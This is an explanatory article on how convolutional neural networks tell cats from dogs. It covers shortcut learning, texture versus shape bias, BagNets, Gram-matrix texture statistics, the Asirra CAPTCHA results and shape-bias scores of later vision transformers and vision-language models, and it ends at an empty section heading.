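# How convolutional networks tell cats from dogs: texture, shortcuts and what the networks have learned

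## How a convolutional network sorts pictures, and what a concept of a cat would add

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer program that turns an image into a score for each category by applying the same small learned filters across the picture, layer after layer. Banks were using CNNs to read cheques in the 1990s, but most computer-vision researchers ignored them until 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, won the ImageNet competition with a network now called AlexNet. ImageNet is a collection of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, including several kinds of cat and many breeds of dog. AlexNet almost halved the error rate of the best competing methods, according to a review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015).

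Accuracy kept rising, and *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error of 3.57% on the ImageNet test set from the combined outputs of several very deep networks. A smaller network in the same family, the 50-layer ResNet-50, is often used in experiments on texture and shape. According to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), ResNet-50 on its own gives the correct label the highest score for about 76% of ImageNet's validation photographs, and one of the five highest scores for about 93%.

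Such figures measure how often the network's labels match the correct ones, but not what in the photograph led to each match. For a cat, it might be the outline, the fur, the shape of one ear or the sofa underneath.

### From pixels to scores

*Deep Neural Networks* (Kriegeskorte, 2015) describes the design of AlexNet for vision scientists. AlexNet takes in a colour photograph of a tabby cat as a square of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the network receives the photograph as 150,528 numbers.

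A filter is a small grid of weights. In AlexNet's first layer each filter covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, which makes 363 weights. The network multiplies each weight *w* by the pixel value *x* beneath it, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and replaces a negative total with zero:

y = max(0, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

The network then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the sum, until it has a 55-by-55 map of how strongly the filter responded at each position. The first layer has 96 filters, so it produces 96 maps. After training, many of these filters respond to edges at a particular angle. One that responds to a diagonal step from dark to light will give high values along both the side of the cat's ear and the stripes of its coat, so this layer does not distinguish the cat's outline from its fur.

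The network then applies pooling, in which each unit takes a small patch of one map and passes on only the largest value in it. If the ear shifts by a pixel or two, the maximum often stays the same, so the response is steadier but loses some information about exact position. The second layer of filters works on the pooled maps of the first and responds to combinations of edges, and later layers continue in the same way. In AlexNet, the maps shrink from 55 positions across to 27 and then 13, while their number rises from 96 to 384 and then falls to 256.

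The patch of the image that can influence a given unit is the unit's receptive field, and it grows from layer to layer. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width. If the filters in successive layers are k₁, k₂, k₃ … wide and move in steps of s₁, s₂, s₃ …, then

r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)s₁ + (k₃ − 1)s₁s₂ + …

Three layers of 3-pixel filters that move one pixel at a time cover 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels, enough for the corner of an eye. If the first layer moves in steps of two, the same stack covers 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11. By the end of ResNet-50, the receptive field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel photograph, according to the *receptive field* code library that accompanies the paper. The design therefore allows a late unit to combine the cat's ears with its tail, though it may not do so to any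 great extent. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the effective field takes up only a fraction of the theoretical one, and that influence within it follows a bell curve, strongest at the centre.

AlexNet ends with three layers in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The last layer has 1,000 units, one for each category. The softmax formula turns their raw scores *s* into positive numbers that add up to one, by dividing e^s for each category by the sum of e^s over all categories. For one photograph of a cat, Geirhos and colleagues report that ResNet-50 gave 71.1% to tabby cat, 17.3% to grey fox and 3.3% to Siamese cat. Because ImageNet divides cats into kinds, they mapped its 1,000 categories to 16 everyday ones before comparing networks with people, and counted tabby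 as cat.

### What the training signal contains

The weights start as random numbers. During training, a program feeds the network labelled photographs in small batches and measures the error of its output. The usual measure, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the share that the network gave to the correct category. A network that spreads its output evenly over 1,000 categories has an error of 6.9 on every picture. If the photograph above had been a training image with the label "tabby", its error would have been 0.34. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and the program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. AlexNet has 60 million weights, and its training made 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs, plus shifted and mirrored copies. This took six days on one workstation.

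The correction to each category's score is proportional to the gap between the target and the output, where the target is 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other. On the tabby photograph, the gap is 0.289 for tabby, whose score is pushed up, and 0.173 for grey fox and 0.033 for Siamese, whose scores are pushed down. The label contributes only a thousand such numbers, one per category, and none of them represents ears, fur, or the fact that a Siamese is a cat and a fox is not.

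So any pattern that raises the tabby score on tabbies and lowers it on other pictures reduces the error, whether it comes from the animal's outline, the stripes of its coat or the cushion it is lying on. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues make this central to their account of how classifiers go wrong in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). This kind of training picks out whatever separates the categories in one dataset, without requiring the network to model what a realistic cat looks like or how fur goes together with four legs and a tail.

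### Texture, shape and the older account

Researchers need separate words for what is in a picture and what is in the network. In their texture paper, Geirhos and colleagues reserve *cue* for a property of the pictured object and *feature* for something the network has learned. A cat's striped coat is a cue, and the background can count as one too, as a property of the scene. A unit that responds to narrow parallel stripes has learned a feature, and it may also respond to a striped deckchair.

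*Texture* is a surface pattern whose statistics stay the same from place to place, as in fur, where one patch looks much like the next. *Local shape* is the contours of small parts, such as an ear or a paw. *Global shape* is the outline of the whole animal and the arrangement of its parts. A silhouette shows only the outer boundary, so it omits the inner contours that show how the body bulges and folds.

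Whether something counts as shape or texture depends on scale. A single bottle has a shape, but Geirhos and colleagues used pictures packed with bottles as textures in their experiments. Kriegeskorte, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, describes texture as shape at a fine scale.

In the mid-2010s, the common view was that CNNs recognize objects by their shape. LeCun and colleagues describe a first layer that detects edges, a second that detects motifs (small arrangements of edges), a third that may assemble motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers that detect objects as combinations of parts. Kriegeskorte wrote that the network "acquires complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes associated with each category". Geirhos and colleagues quote both passages and call this view the shape hypothesis, but they report that standard networks mostly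 classify by texture when it conflicts with shape.

Their quotation from Kriegeskorte, though, omits a sentence in which he explains that by shape he means features defined by brightness and colour, at various levels of complexity. A patch of tabby fur could qualify, so his claim was broader than the quotation suggests, and harder to refute with a test that sets outline against fur. The account by LeCun and colleagues is also ambiguous, because a "combination" of parts could mean two ears above two eyes above a nose, or only that ears, eyes and a nose all appear somewhere in the picture.

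Part of the support for the shape account came from a method by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, which traces a unit's response back to the piece of the image that caused it. In the higher layers, these pieces are often recognisable parts of objects. Kriegeskorte reproduces some of these pictures but warns against reading too much into them, because the units shown were chosen for being easy to interpret and may be atypical. The pictures also don't show how much the final score depends on any one unit.

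LeCun and colleagues illustrate what a classifier must achieve with the Samoyed, a white dog that resembles a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may have very little in common pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same position against similar backgrounds may look almost the same. The network has to respond to the small differences between dog and wolf and ignore the large differences between photographs of Samoyeds. LeCun and colleagues argue that a stack of 5 to 20 layers can compute functions that do both, but which function a network learns also depends on the training photographs. If most of the wolves were photographed among trees and most of the Samoyeds on lawns, the network could also lower its error by responding to the trees and grass.

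### Shortcuts

A rule based on the lawn would be a *shortcut*, which Geirhos and colleagues defined in 2020 as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. They do not think the problem is unique to machines. In one of their examples, which rests on a colleague's recollection from the early 1990s, rats in a maze seemed to tell colours apart. They could no longer do so once the experimenters controlled for smell, because they had been following the odour of the paint.

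The framework sorts decision rules into nested sets. The widest contains every possible rule. The next contains the rules that give correct answers on the training images. Some of these rules fit only accidents of those images and fail a *same-source test*, which uses new images collected in the same way (an i.i.d. test, for "independent and identically distributed"). Rules that pass the same-source test form a smaller set, which includes shortcuts. The smallest set contains the rules that also pass *changed-conditions tests*, which use images that differ from the training images in some known way.

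They demonstrate the idea with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than random guessing when the layout changed, so it had learned to classify by position. At least two other rules would have scored as well on the new pictures with the same layout. One uses shape, and the other uses the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Here is how each rule performs, with memorisation added for comparison.

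| Rule for telling stars from moons | Training images | Same-source test | Positions changed | Sizes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Match against memorised training images | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Position in the frame | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Number of white pixels | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
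| Shape | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Testing a network under changed conditions reveals a shortcut only if the change disrupts that shortcut. A network that counts white pixels would pass the test with new positions, and an experimenter who ran only that test might conclude that it recognises shapes. The shortcuts available also depend on the network's design. The network in this experiment was not convolutional, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a CNN's design would have prevented it from using position. A CNN could still have counted white pixels.

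"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" uses the term "intended solution" for the rule that people have in mind, and notes that this rule depends on who is judging. For telling stars from moons, most people would say the rule is shape. For cats, nobody can write the rule down, which is why engineers train networks on examples. The framework therefore measures a network against human expectations, and a network that fails has often generalised well, but in a way people did not expect. For example, standard networks label certain abstract patterns "guitar" with high certainty, although nothing in their training images looked like those patterns.

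Geirhos and colleagues say that a good changed-conditions test should differ in a definite way from the training images, have a clear right answer, and be difficult for most current networks. Tests that researchers choose because networks fail them expose shortcuts well, but they give a poor estimate of how often a network will go wrong in ordinary use.

### What a person can do with the concept

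For cats, a list of changed conditions can start from what people manage without special practice. Someone who has learned what a cat is can usually recognise one:

- in a line drawing, which leaves out the fur and keeps the contours
- as a silhouette, which also leaves out the eyes, the mouth and every other inner contour
- in an unusual pose, such as curled up behind a pillow or in the middle of a leap
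- in an unfamiliar setting, such as a boat or a snowfield
- from behind, with the face out of view.

Each item removes or changes something different. A rule based on fur would fail on drawings and silhouettes, but it might do very well on a cat that is curled up or facing away, since the coat is still visible. A rule based on faces could work on drawings and in strange settings, but it would fail on the cat seen from behind. Success on one item is therefore weak evidence of success on the others, and the pattern of passes and failures is more informative than the total.

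These changes affect people too. People react faster when an object appears where they expect it, but research cited in the shortcut paper by Geirhos and colleagues found that missing context affects people's answers much less than a network's. People have also usually seen many drawings, whereas a network trained only on photographs may not have seen any before the test. Geirhos and colleagues raise this problem about their own experiments with silhouettes and edge drawings. A network may fail on these partly because the whole image is unlike anything in its training, as well as because the fur is missing.

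## Classifiers that see only colour, texture or small patches

Researchers can avoid the problem of unfamiliar-looking silhouettes and drawings by leaving the photographs as they are and restricting the classifier. If a classifier that cannot detect an animal's outline still names the animal correctly, the photographs must contain enough other information to identify it.

### The Asirra test

Some of the earliest evidence of this kind came from computer security. In *Asirra*, Elson, Douceur and colleagues (2007) proposed a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to tell people from programs. The user sees 12 photographs of cats and dogs and picks out the cats. Petfinder.com, a pet-adoption site, supplied three million photographs in exchange for an "adopt me" link under each one. In user studies, people passed 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds.

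A program that guessed at random on each of the 12 photographs would pass once in 4,096 (2¹²) attempts on average. Elson and colleagues expected computers to have no better than a 1 in 54,000 chance of passing "barring a major advance in machine vision". That is worse than random guessing, so the figure presumably allows for the safeguards they proposed adding to the basic test.

A year later, *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA* (Golle, 2008) described a program that labelled 82.7% of the photographs correctly. It used a combination of support-vector machines rather than a CNN. Support-vector machines take a fixed list of measurements for each picture and look for the boundary that separates two categories by the widest margin. Some of the program's measurements described colour and the rest texture.

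For colour, Golle divided the possible combinations of hue, saturation and brightness into 1,000 boxes and recorded whether any pixel in the photograph fell into each box. He then divided the photograph into 9 cells and did the same for each cell with 640 larger boxes, and repeated this with 25 cells and 360 boxes. This gives 1,000 + 9 × 640 + 25 × 360 = 15,760 yes-or-no entries per photograph.

For texture, he collected 5,000 tiles of 5 by 5 pixels from the photographs, keeping only tiles that differed clearly from one another. The program compared each tile with every position in a photograph and recorded how close the best match was. In a photograph 250 pixels wide, a tile might show a few hairs or a bit of carpet, but usually not an ear. In its final answer, the program gave two-thirds of the weight to colour and one-third to texture.

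The program must get all 12 photographs right to pass. If its errors are independent, its chance of passing is 0.827¹², or about 10%. Golle gives 10.3%, which is over 400 times the chance of passing by tossing a coin for each photograph. He advised against using Asirra without additional safeguards.

Neither set of measurements describes the animal's outline or separates the animal from its surroundings. The grid of cells also roughly records where each colour appears, so if dogs stood on grass more often than cats did, green in the bottom row would have helped the program. The 82.7% accuracy therefore measures how well colour and fine texture predict the category in these photographs, and an unknown part of it may come from backgrounds such as lawns and sofas.

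### Face shape and fur

In *Cats and Dogs* (2012), Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues built separate models for shape and fur to compare the two on the same pictures. They collected 7,349 photographs of 12 cat breeds and 25 dog breeds, mostly from websites where owners post pictures of their pets. They left out pictures that were poorly lit or showed the pet off-centre or wearing clothes.

Their shape model covers only the face, because the bodies of cats and dogs bend too much. A caption in Parkhi (2011), *Classification, Detection and Segmentation of Deformable Animals in Images*, describes the variation in cats' shape and layout as "(almost) unconstrained". On a standard test of finding whole objects in photographs, the same type of model scored 31.7% for cats and 22.1% for dogs, against 54% for bicycles.

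The model consists of one large template for the face and eight smaller ones for its parts, connected by imaginary springs. Each template responds to edges at particular angles. A part can sit slightly out of place, but the further it stretches its spring, the lower the score. Parkhi and colleagues trained one such model on cat faces and another on dog faces, ran both over each photograph, and kept the best score from each. A support-vector machine then classified the photograph as cat or dog using only those two scores.

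The fur model takes small patches of the photograph, every six pixels and at four sizes, and records the directions of the edges in each. It matches each patch to one of 4,000 typical patches, known as visual words, and counts how often each word occurs. In the simplest version, the counts cover the whole photograph and each of its quarters. The other versions add separate counts for the head, or for the head and the body, after a program has located them.

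| Information used | Correct answers, cat or dog |
|---|---|
| Face shape | 94.21% |
| Fur model, whole photograph | 82.56% |
| Fur model, with separate counts for the head | 85.06% |
| Fur model, with separate counts for head and body | 87.78% |
| Face shape and fur model, whole photograph | 94.88% |
| Face shape and fur model, with head | 95.07% |
| Face shape and fur model, with head and body | 94.89% |

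Face shape was a much better cue than fur, and adding the fur model improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. Even when Parkhi and colleagues used hand-drawn outlines of the animals, the combined accuracy rose only to 95.37%.

The labels "shape" and "fur" are only approximate, though. The face model captures the contours and arrangement of the eyes, nose and muzzle, but not the outline of the animal. The fur model counts patches from the entire photograph, including the background, and some of its visual words could describe the corner of an eye. The better versions of this model also use the head position found by the face detector.

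The results were different when the task was to name the breed. For the 12 breeds of cat, the most detailed fur model scored 64.27% on its own and 63.48% with face shape added. For the 25 breeds of dog, adding face shape raised the score from 54.31% to 55.68%. Face shape can therefore be almost enough to tell a cat from a dog but add little when identifying a cat's breed. ImageNet's categories include many breeds, so coat patterns are more useful to a network trained on them than to one that only has to separate cats from dogs.

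Parkhi and colleagues also tried the face model on 24,990 photographs from Asirra, without training it on any of them. It labelled 92.9% correctly, enough to pass the 12-photograph test about 42% of the time. Its accuracy was only slightly lower than on their own collection, which suggests that it had not relied much on how those photographs were chosen. They did not try the fur model on Asirra because they had too few training pictures for it. The difference between their 92.9% and Golle's 82.7% cannot be attributed to shape versus texture alone, because the two programs also differ in design and training data.

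Some of Asirra's photographs later became the data for Dogs vs. Cats, a contest on the data-science site Kaggle. PyImageSearch's *k-NN classifier for image classification* (2016) used the same photographs to introduce beginners to one of the simplest methods of sorting pictures.

### BagNets

A bag-of-features method counts visual words without regard to their position, much as some programs classify a document by its words and ignore their order. Before CNNs took over, the best of these methods ranked the correct label among their top five categories for up to 75% of ImageNet images, a measure called top-5 accuracy. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, asked how far the approach could go if a modern network learned the features. Brendel and Bethge also co-wrote the texture paper by Geirhos and colleagues,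 so the two studies are not independent.

Their networks, called BagNets, come in three versions, with patches of 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. The 33-pixel version classifies a photograph as follows:

1. It takes a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of a photograph 224 pixels wide, and turns it into 2,048 feature values.
2. From these values alone, it calculates how strongly the patch counts for or against each of the 1,000 categories.
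3. It repeats this for patches all over the photograph.
4. It averages the patch scores for each category, and the softmax formula turns the averages into the final output.

A BagNet is almost the same as ResNet-50, except that most of the 3×3 filters are replaced with 1×1 filters. These still transform the features, but they don't enlarge the receptive field, which is the patch of the image that each feature depends on.

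If n patches give the scores e₁, e₂ … eₙ for a category, the score for the whole photograph is

s = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

Suppose a photograph has only four patches, and their scores for "tabby" are 6 for an ear, 4 for each of two patches of fur, and −2 for a piece of sofa. The average is 3. It is still 3 if someone cuts up the photograph and puts the ear below the sofa, because the order of the terms doesn't change a sum. Brendel and Bethge point out that, for such a model, five loose wheels would be stronger evidence of a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

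This method works much better than one might expect. Geirhos and colleagues list these top-5 accuracies on ImageNet:

| Network | Patch width | Share of the photograph in one patch | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 2.2% | 86.4% |
| ResNet-50 | No such limit | – | 92.9% |

Brendel and Bethge's own figures are slightly higher, at 80.5% for patches 17 pixels wide and 87.6% for patches 33 pixels wide. They note that the 17-pixel patches are enough to match AlexNet's accuracy.

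Top-5 accuracy is a lenient measure, since a network's answer counts as correct if any of its five highest-ranked labels is right, even when all five are similar terriers. The gap between the networks also looks larger in errors than in accuracy. BagNet-33 misses the correct label on 13.6% of the photographs and ResNet-50 on 7.1%, so restricting the network to small patches nearly doubles the error rate.

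Because the final score is a plain average, anyone can see how much each patch contributed. In a sample of ten test images, most of the evidence lay on or around the objects. Eyes and legs were important for animals, while the forest behind a deer contributed very little. Brendel and Bethge also searched the validation photographs for the highest-scoring patches in a given category. For flamingos these were beaks, which the networks easily confused with those of other birds, such as storks. For the tench, a large fish, they were often human fingers against a greenish background, because many of the photographs show anglers holding up their catch.

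A 33-pixel patch can contain a beak, which is a local shape rather than a texture. The success of BagNets is therefore evidence that small patches are enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, a weaker claim than saying texture is enough. BagNet-9 comes closer to testing texture, though even a 9-pixel patch can contain a short piece of contour.

BagNet-33 can classify images almost as accurately without using the strength of the evidence in each patch. Brendel and Bethge replaced every patch score with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 if it was below, so the network could only count the patches above the threshold. With a suitable threshold, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 percentage points of the original.

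### Whether ordinary networks work in the same way

None of this proves that an ordinary CNN relies on small patches. Late units in ResNet-50 can respond to the whole photograph, and two classifiers can use different rules yet agree on nearly every picture, just as the rules for stars and moons agreed until the conditions changed. Brendel and Bethge therefore ran several tests on standard networks: ResNet-50, its 152-layer relative ResNet-152, DenseNet-169 and the 16-layer VGG-16.

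The BagNet paper first compares the category scores of VGG-16 with those of the BagNets. The correlation was 0.70 for 9-pixel patches, 0.79 for 17-pixel patches and 0.88 for 33-pixel patches. In the paper, this is only a first hint, since the correlation doesn't show how either network arrived at its scores. Any two accurate classifiers will tend to agree, because both give high scores to the correct category. BagNet-33 and the standard networks also did well and badly on much the same categories, but this could mean that some categories are harder for any method.

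The next test concerned how evidence from different parts of a photograph combines. In the example with four patches, suppose a blank patch scores 0. Blanking out the ear lowers the average by 1.5, and blanking out one patch of fur lowers it by 1. Blanking out both lowers it by 2.5, because a BagNet scores each patch separately and averages the scores. In a network that checks whether the ear is in the right place above the fur, the combined drop need not equal the sum of the two separate drops, because once the ear is gone, the position of the fur may no longer matter.

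Brendel and Bethge divided photographs into a grid of squares and replaced every second square in every second row, about a quarter of the picture, with its average colour. They replaced the squares one at a time and then all together, and checked how closely the sum of the separate losses tracked the joint loss. In VGG-16, parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart interacted little, so over those distances the network behaved much like a BagNet. The interactions were stronger in the deeper and more accurate networks.

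In another test, Brendel and Bethge checked whether the networks depend on the same parts of the photograph as a BagNet does. They masked the 100 squares, each 8 by 8 pixels, that a BagNet had picked out as the strongest evidence, which together cover about 13% of the photograph. For comparison, they also masked the squares picked out by four established methods that, unlike the BagNet, use the internals of the network being tested. The table gives the average probability that each network still assigned to its original answer. A lower number means that the masked squares mattered more.

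| Network | Squares chosen by BagNet-17 | Squares chosen by the best of the four methods |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.151 | 0.162 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.379 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.326 | 0.423 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.371 | 0.479 |

The BagNet had no access to the other networks, yet it found the squares that mattered to them better than methods that had access. This is good evidence that the standard networks use the same parts of the picture as the BagNet, but weaker evidence that they use them in the same way, because a network that checked the position of the eyes relative to the nose would also do badly with the eyes covered. The deeper networks were again less affected than VGG-16, which Brendel and Bethge take as a sign that the deeper networks use relationships over longer distances.

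In the abstract of their paper, they suggest that CNNs improved on older bag-of-features methods mostly through better fine-tuning, rather than by classifying images in a different way. Their results fit that account well for VGG-16 but less well for ResNet-50 and its deeper relatives. In the discussion, they are more cautious and propose that many networks follow a similar strategy "at least in part".

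### Classification from texture statistics

A separate line of evidence starts from a mathematical description of texture. In 2015, Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge described a texture by recording which features in a CNN respond together. For two feature maps i and j in the same layer, they multiplied the responses at each position p and added up the products:

Gᵢⱼ = Fᵢ₁Fⱼ₁ + Fᵢ₂Fⱼ₂ + … = Σₚ FᵢₚFⱼₚ

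The table of these sums for all pairs of maps is called a Gram matrix. If one map responds to narrow stripes and another to orange, their entry is large when the stripes are orange, wherever they are in the picture. A layer with 256 maps gives a 256 by 256 table, and none of its entries records a position.

According to Geirhos and colleagues, Gatys and his co-authors found that a simple linear classifier using only these Gram matrices was hardly less accurate than the original network. Like the BagNet results, this shows that a description without positions can be enough. But a unit in a late layer may respond to a large part of the photograph, so it could register that two ears sit above two eyes. The Gram matrix would then discard where the face was in the picture, but not how its parts were arranged. BagNets can't register any arrangement wider than their patches.

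An algorithm can also use the same statistics to make new pictures. It starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the Gram matrices match those of a given photograph. The result has similar fur, eyes and edges, but they are scattered across the frame. When Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs scrambled this way, its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. People found many of the scrambled pictures much harder to recognise than the originals.

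This is more direct evidence than the accuracy of a BagNet, because VGG-16 could use the arrangement of parts and still did well without it. However, the algorithm preserves the feature statistics of a CNN, so it may keep just what a similar network needs and discard things that matter more to people. The method also fails to produce usable pictures from the features of ResNets and DenseNets. Brendel and Bethge say nobody fully understands why, but they suggest the cause may be the stronger interactions between distant parts of the image in these networks.

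## Pictures in which shape and texture disagree

VGG-16 recognised most of the scrambled photographs, so it can often identify an animal without the arrangement of its parts. This doesn't show what determines its answer on an ordinary photograph of a cat, where the outline and the fur both indicate "cat". Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which the two indicate different categories. The best-known one combines the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People still see a cat, but ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 63.9% to Indian elephant, 26.4% to indri (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% to black swan, leaving about 0.1% for all other categories, including every kind of cat.

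### How the experiment worked

The pictures came from style transfer, a method that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge published in 2016. It uses Gram matrices, their way of describing texture without recording position. The algorithm takes one photograph for shape and another for texture, then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until the CNN's features at each position resemble those of the first photograph and the Gram matrices resemble those of the second. The cat's contours stay in place, and wrinkled skin replaces the fur.

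Geirhos and colleagues took the shapes from 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, dog, elephant, bicycle and clock. They took the textures from 48 pictures, three per category. The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. The researchers replaced any source picture that one of their four networks misclassified, because if a network cannot recognise a texture by itself, its failure to classify a combined picture by that texture is not evidence that it relies more on shape.

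Pairing each of 16 shape categories with each of 16 texture categories gives 256 combinations, and five pictures of each make 1,280. The shape and texture come from the same category in 80 of these and conflict in the other 1,200.

Ten people looked at the pictures in a dark cabin. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds according to the paper's main text, or 200 according to its appendix. The shorter time fits the trial length given in the appendix. A noise pattern followed, to limit further processing in the visual system and make the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The experimenters asked them to choose the object they saw, without mentioning shape or texture, and told them there was "no right or wrong answer".

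The score, known as shape bias, counts only the answers that match one of the two categories:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, repeated the test on ResNet-50 and also reported how often its answer matched either the shape or the texture. Their percentages correspond to about 180 shape answers, 628 texture answers and 392 answers that matched neither. The score counts only the shape and texture answers, so it is 180 / 808, or 22.3%, and leaves out about a third of the pictures.

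These are the original results:

| Viewer | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

All four networks chose texture more often than shape, though AlexNet, the oldest, came fairly close to an even split. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar preference for texture in a much deeper network (ResNet-152), a compressed one (SqueezeNet) and a ResNet-101 trained on a different collection of photographs, Open Images.

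They also checked how much the human result depended on the instructions. Ten new participants, told to ignore the texture and name the shape, answered almost exactly like the first group. Another ten were told to ignore the shape and name the texture, but their shape bias was still about 70%, as Gavrikov and colleagues report from the same data. People evidently find it hard to disregard an object's shape even when they try.

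This may not be true of primates in general. Zaidi and Kar (2024), in *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, trained two macaques to tell objects apart in photographs and then showed them the pictures by Geirhos and colleagues. When shape and texture agreed, the monkeys recognised 80% to 89% of the objects, depending on the shape. When shape and texture conflicted, their accuracy varied widely and fell to 14% for elephants with a chair texture. This is a short conference abstract about two animals, but it suggests that having a primate's visual system does not guarantee a strong and consistent preference for shape.

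### Earlier tests with conflicting cues

Children tend to rely on shape when they learn the names of objects, and before this experiment other researchers had looked for the same shape bias in CNNs. Geirhos and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Samuel Ritter and co-authors as finding that CNNs have a similar bias, relying more on shape than on colour. They also cite a 2018 study by Hossein Hosseini and others as evidence to the contrary.

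Ritter's result and the elephant-skin cat are compatible. A network that favours texture over shape and shape over colour would look texture-biased in one experiment and shape-biased in the other. "Shape bias" is always a preference for shape over some particular alternative, so a score from one kind of conflict does not carry over to another.

In 2018, Nicholas Baker and colleagues came closer to the later design by using pictures that confined the conflicting texture to the object. They gave their conclusion as the paper's title, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. This is a narrower claim than a preference for texture, because it would also be true of a network that ignored a cat's outline and relied on local shape, such as the contours of the ears and eyes.

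### Scores of later models

Researchers have since tested many other designs on the same 1,200 pictures, including vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and, unlike a CNN, can combine information from any two patches, however far apart, starting in its first layer. The table gives some of the measurements by Gavrikov and colleagues. The last column shows how often the model named either the shape or the texture.

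| Model | Shape bias | Either cue named |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, trained on ImageNet | 28.6% | 65.8% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16), first trained on a larger version of ImageNet | 45.4% | 63.7% |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 20.8% | 71.8% |
| CLIP with a large vision transformer | 59.8% | 83.8% |
| The same CLIP transformer after further training on ImageNet | 32.1% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4V | 47.9% | 69.8% |
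| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 64.1% | 82.3% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3% | 89.3% |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 73.8% | 72.3% |

CLIP trains a network to match photographs with their captions. The network then classifies a picture by choosing the category name that fits it best. CLIP's ResNet-50 scored no higher than the ordinary one, even though captions often describe a whole scene and could plausibly encourage attention to whole objects. Only the versions with a transformer reached about 60%. Further training on ImageNet lowered the transformer's score to 32.1%, though it named one of the two cues about as often as before. The score therefore depends on both the network's design and the labels it last learned from.

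The last four models in the table are vision-language models, which connect an image network to a language model so that people can ask questions about a picture. Gavrikov and colleagues gave them the list of 16 categories and asked which best described the image. In a second test, the models wrote a short caption instead. Among the models that could do both, the average shape bias was 61.6% with the list and 63.9% with captions. GPT-4V's low score is hard to interpret because the model refused to answer about one question in ten. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the systems that have replaced them.

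Model size does not explain the differences. InternVL-Chat 1.1 contains a vision transformer with 6 billion parameters, built as an open alternative to the 22-billion-parameter ViT-22B. InternVL-Chat 1.2+, the successor to version 1.1, has a larger language model but scored lower, at 61.1% against 68.3%.

Rewording the question can also change these models' answers. When Gavrikov and colleagues asked for the "primary texture" in the image instead of the best description, the answers shifted towards texture. Asking for the "primary shape" made less difference, perhaps because the models already favoured shape. Gavrikov and colleagues then used another language model to write prompts and repeatedly revise them based on the resulting scores. Depending on the prompt, the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 ranged from 49% to 72%, with little change in how often its answer matched either the shape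 or the texture.

The wording of a question can make a model use a cue that it would otherwise have left unused, so the image network must pass on information about both shape and texture. A model whose answer doesn't reflect the elephant skin may still have detected it at an earlier stage. However, when Gavrikov and colleagues looked at the probabilities behind the answers of three models, they found that nearly all of the probability usually went to a single option. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, shape and texture were the two most probable options for only 17.7% of the pictures.

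The highest scores come from image generators used as classifiers, with a program checking which category name best accounts for a picture. Gavrikov and colleagues describe these generative classifiers, which Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Robert Geirhos studied, as the only known models with a human-level shape bias. They mention noise as a possible reason. Many image generators learn by removing noise from pictures, and Jaini and co-authors found that adding similar noise while training an ordinary ResNet greatly raised its shape bias too. Noise hides fine texture before it hides a large outline, so it makes texture a less dependable cue.

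### Are the two cues equally strong?

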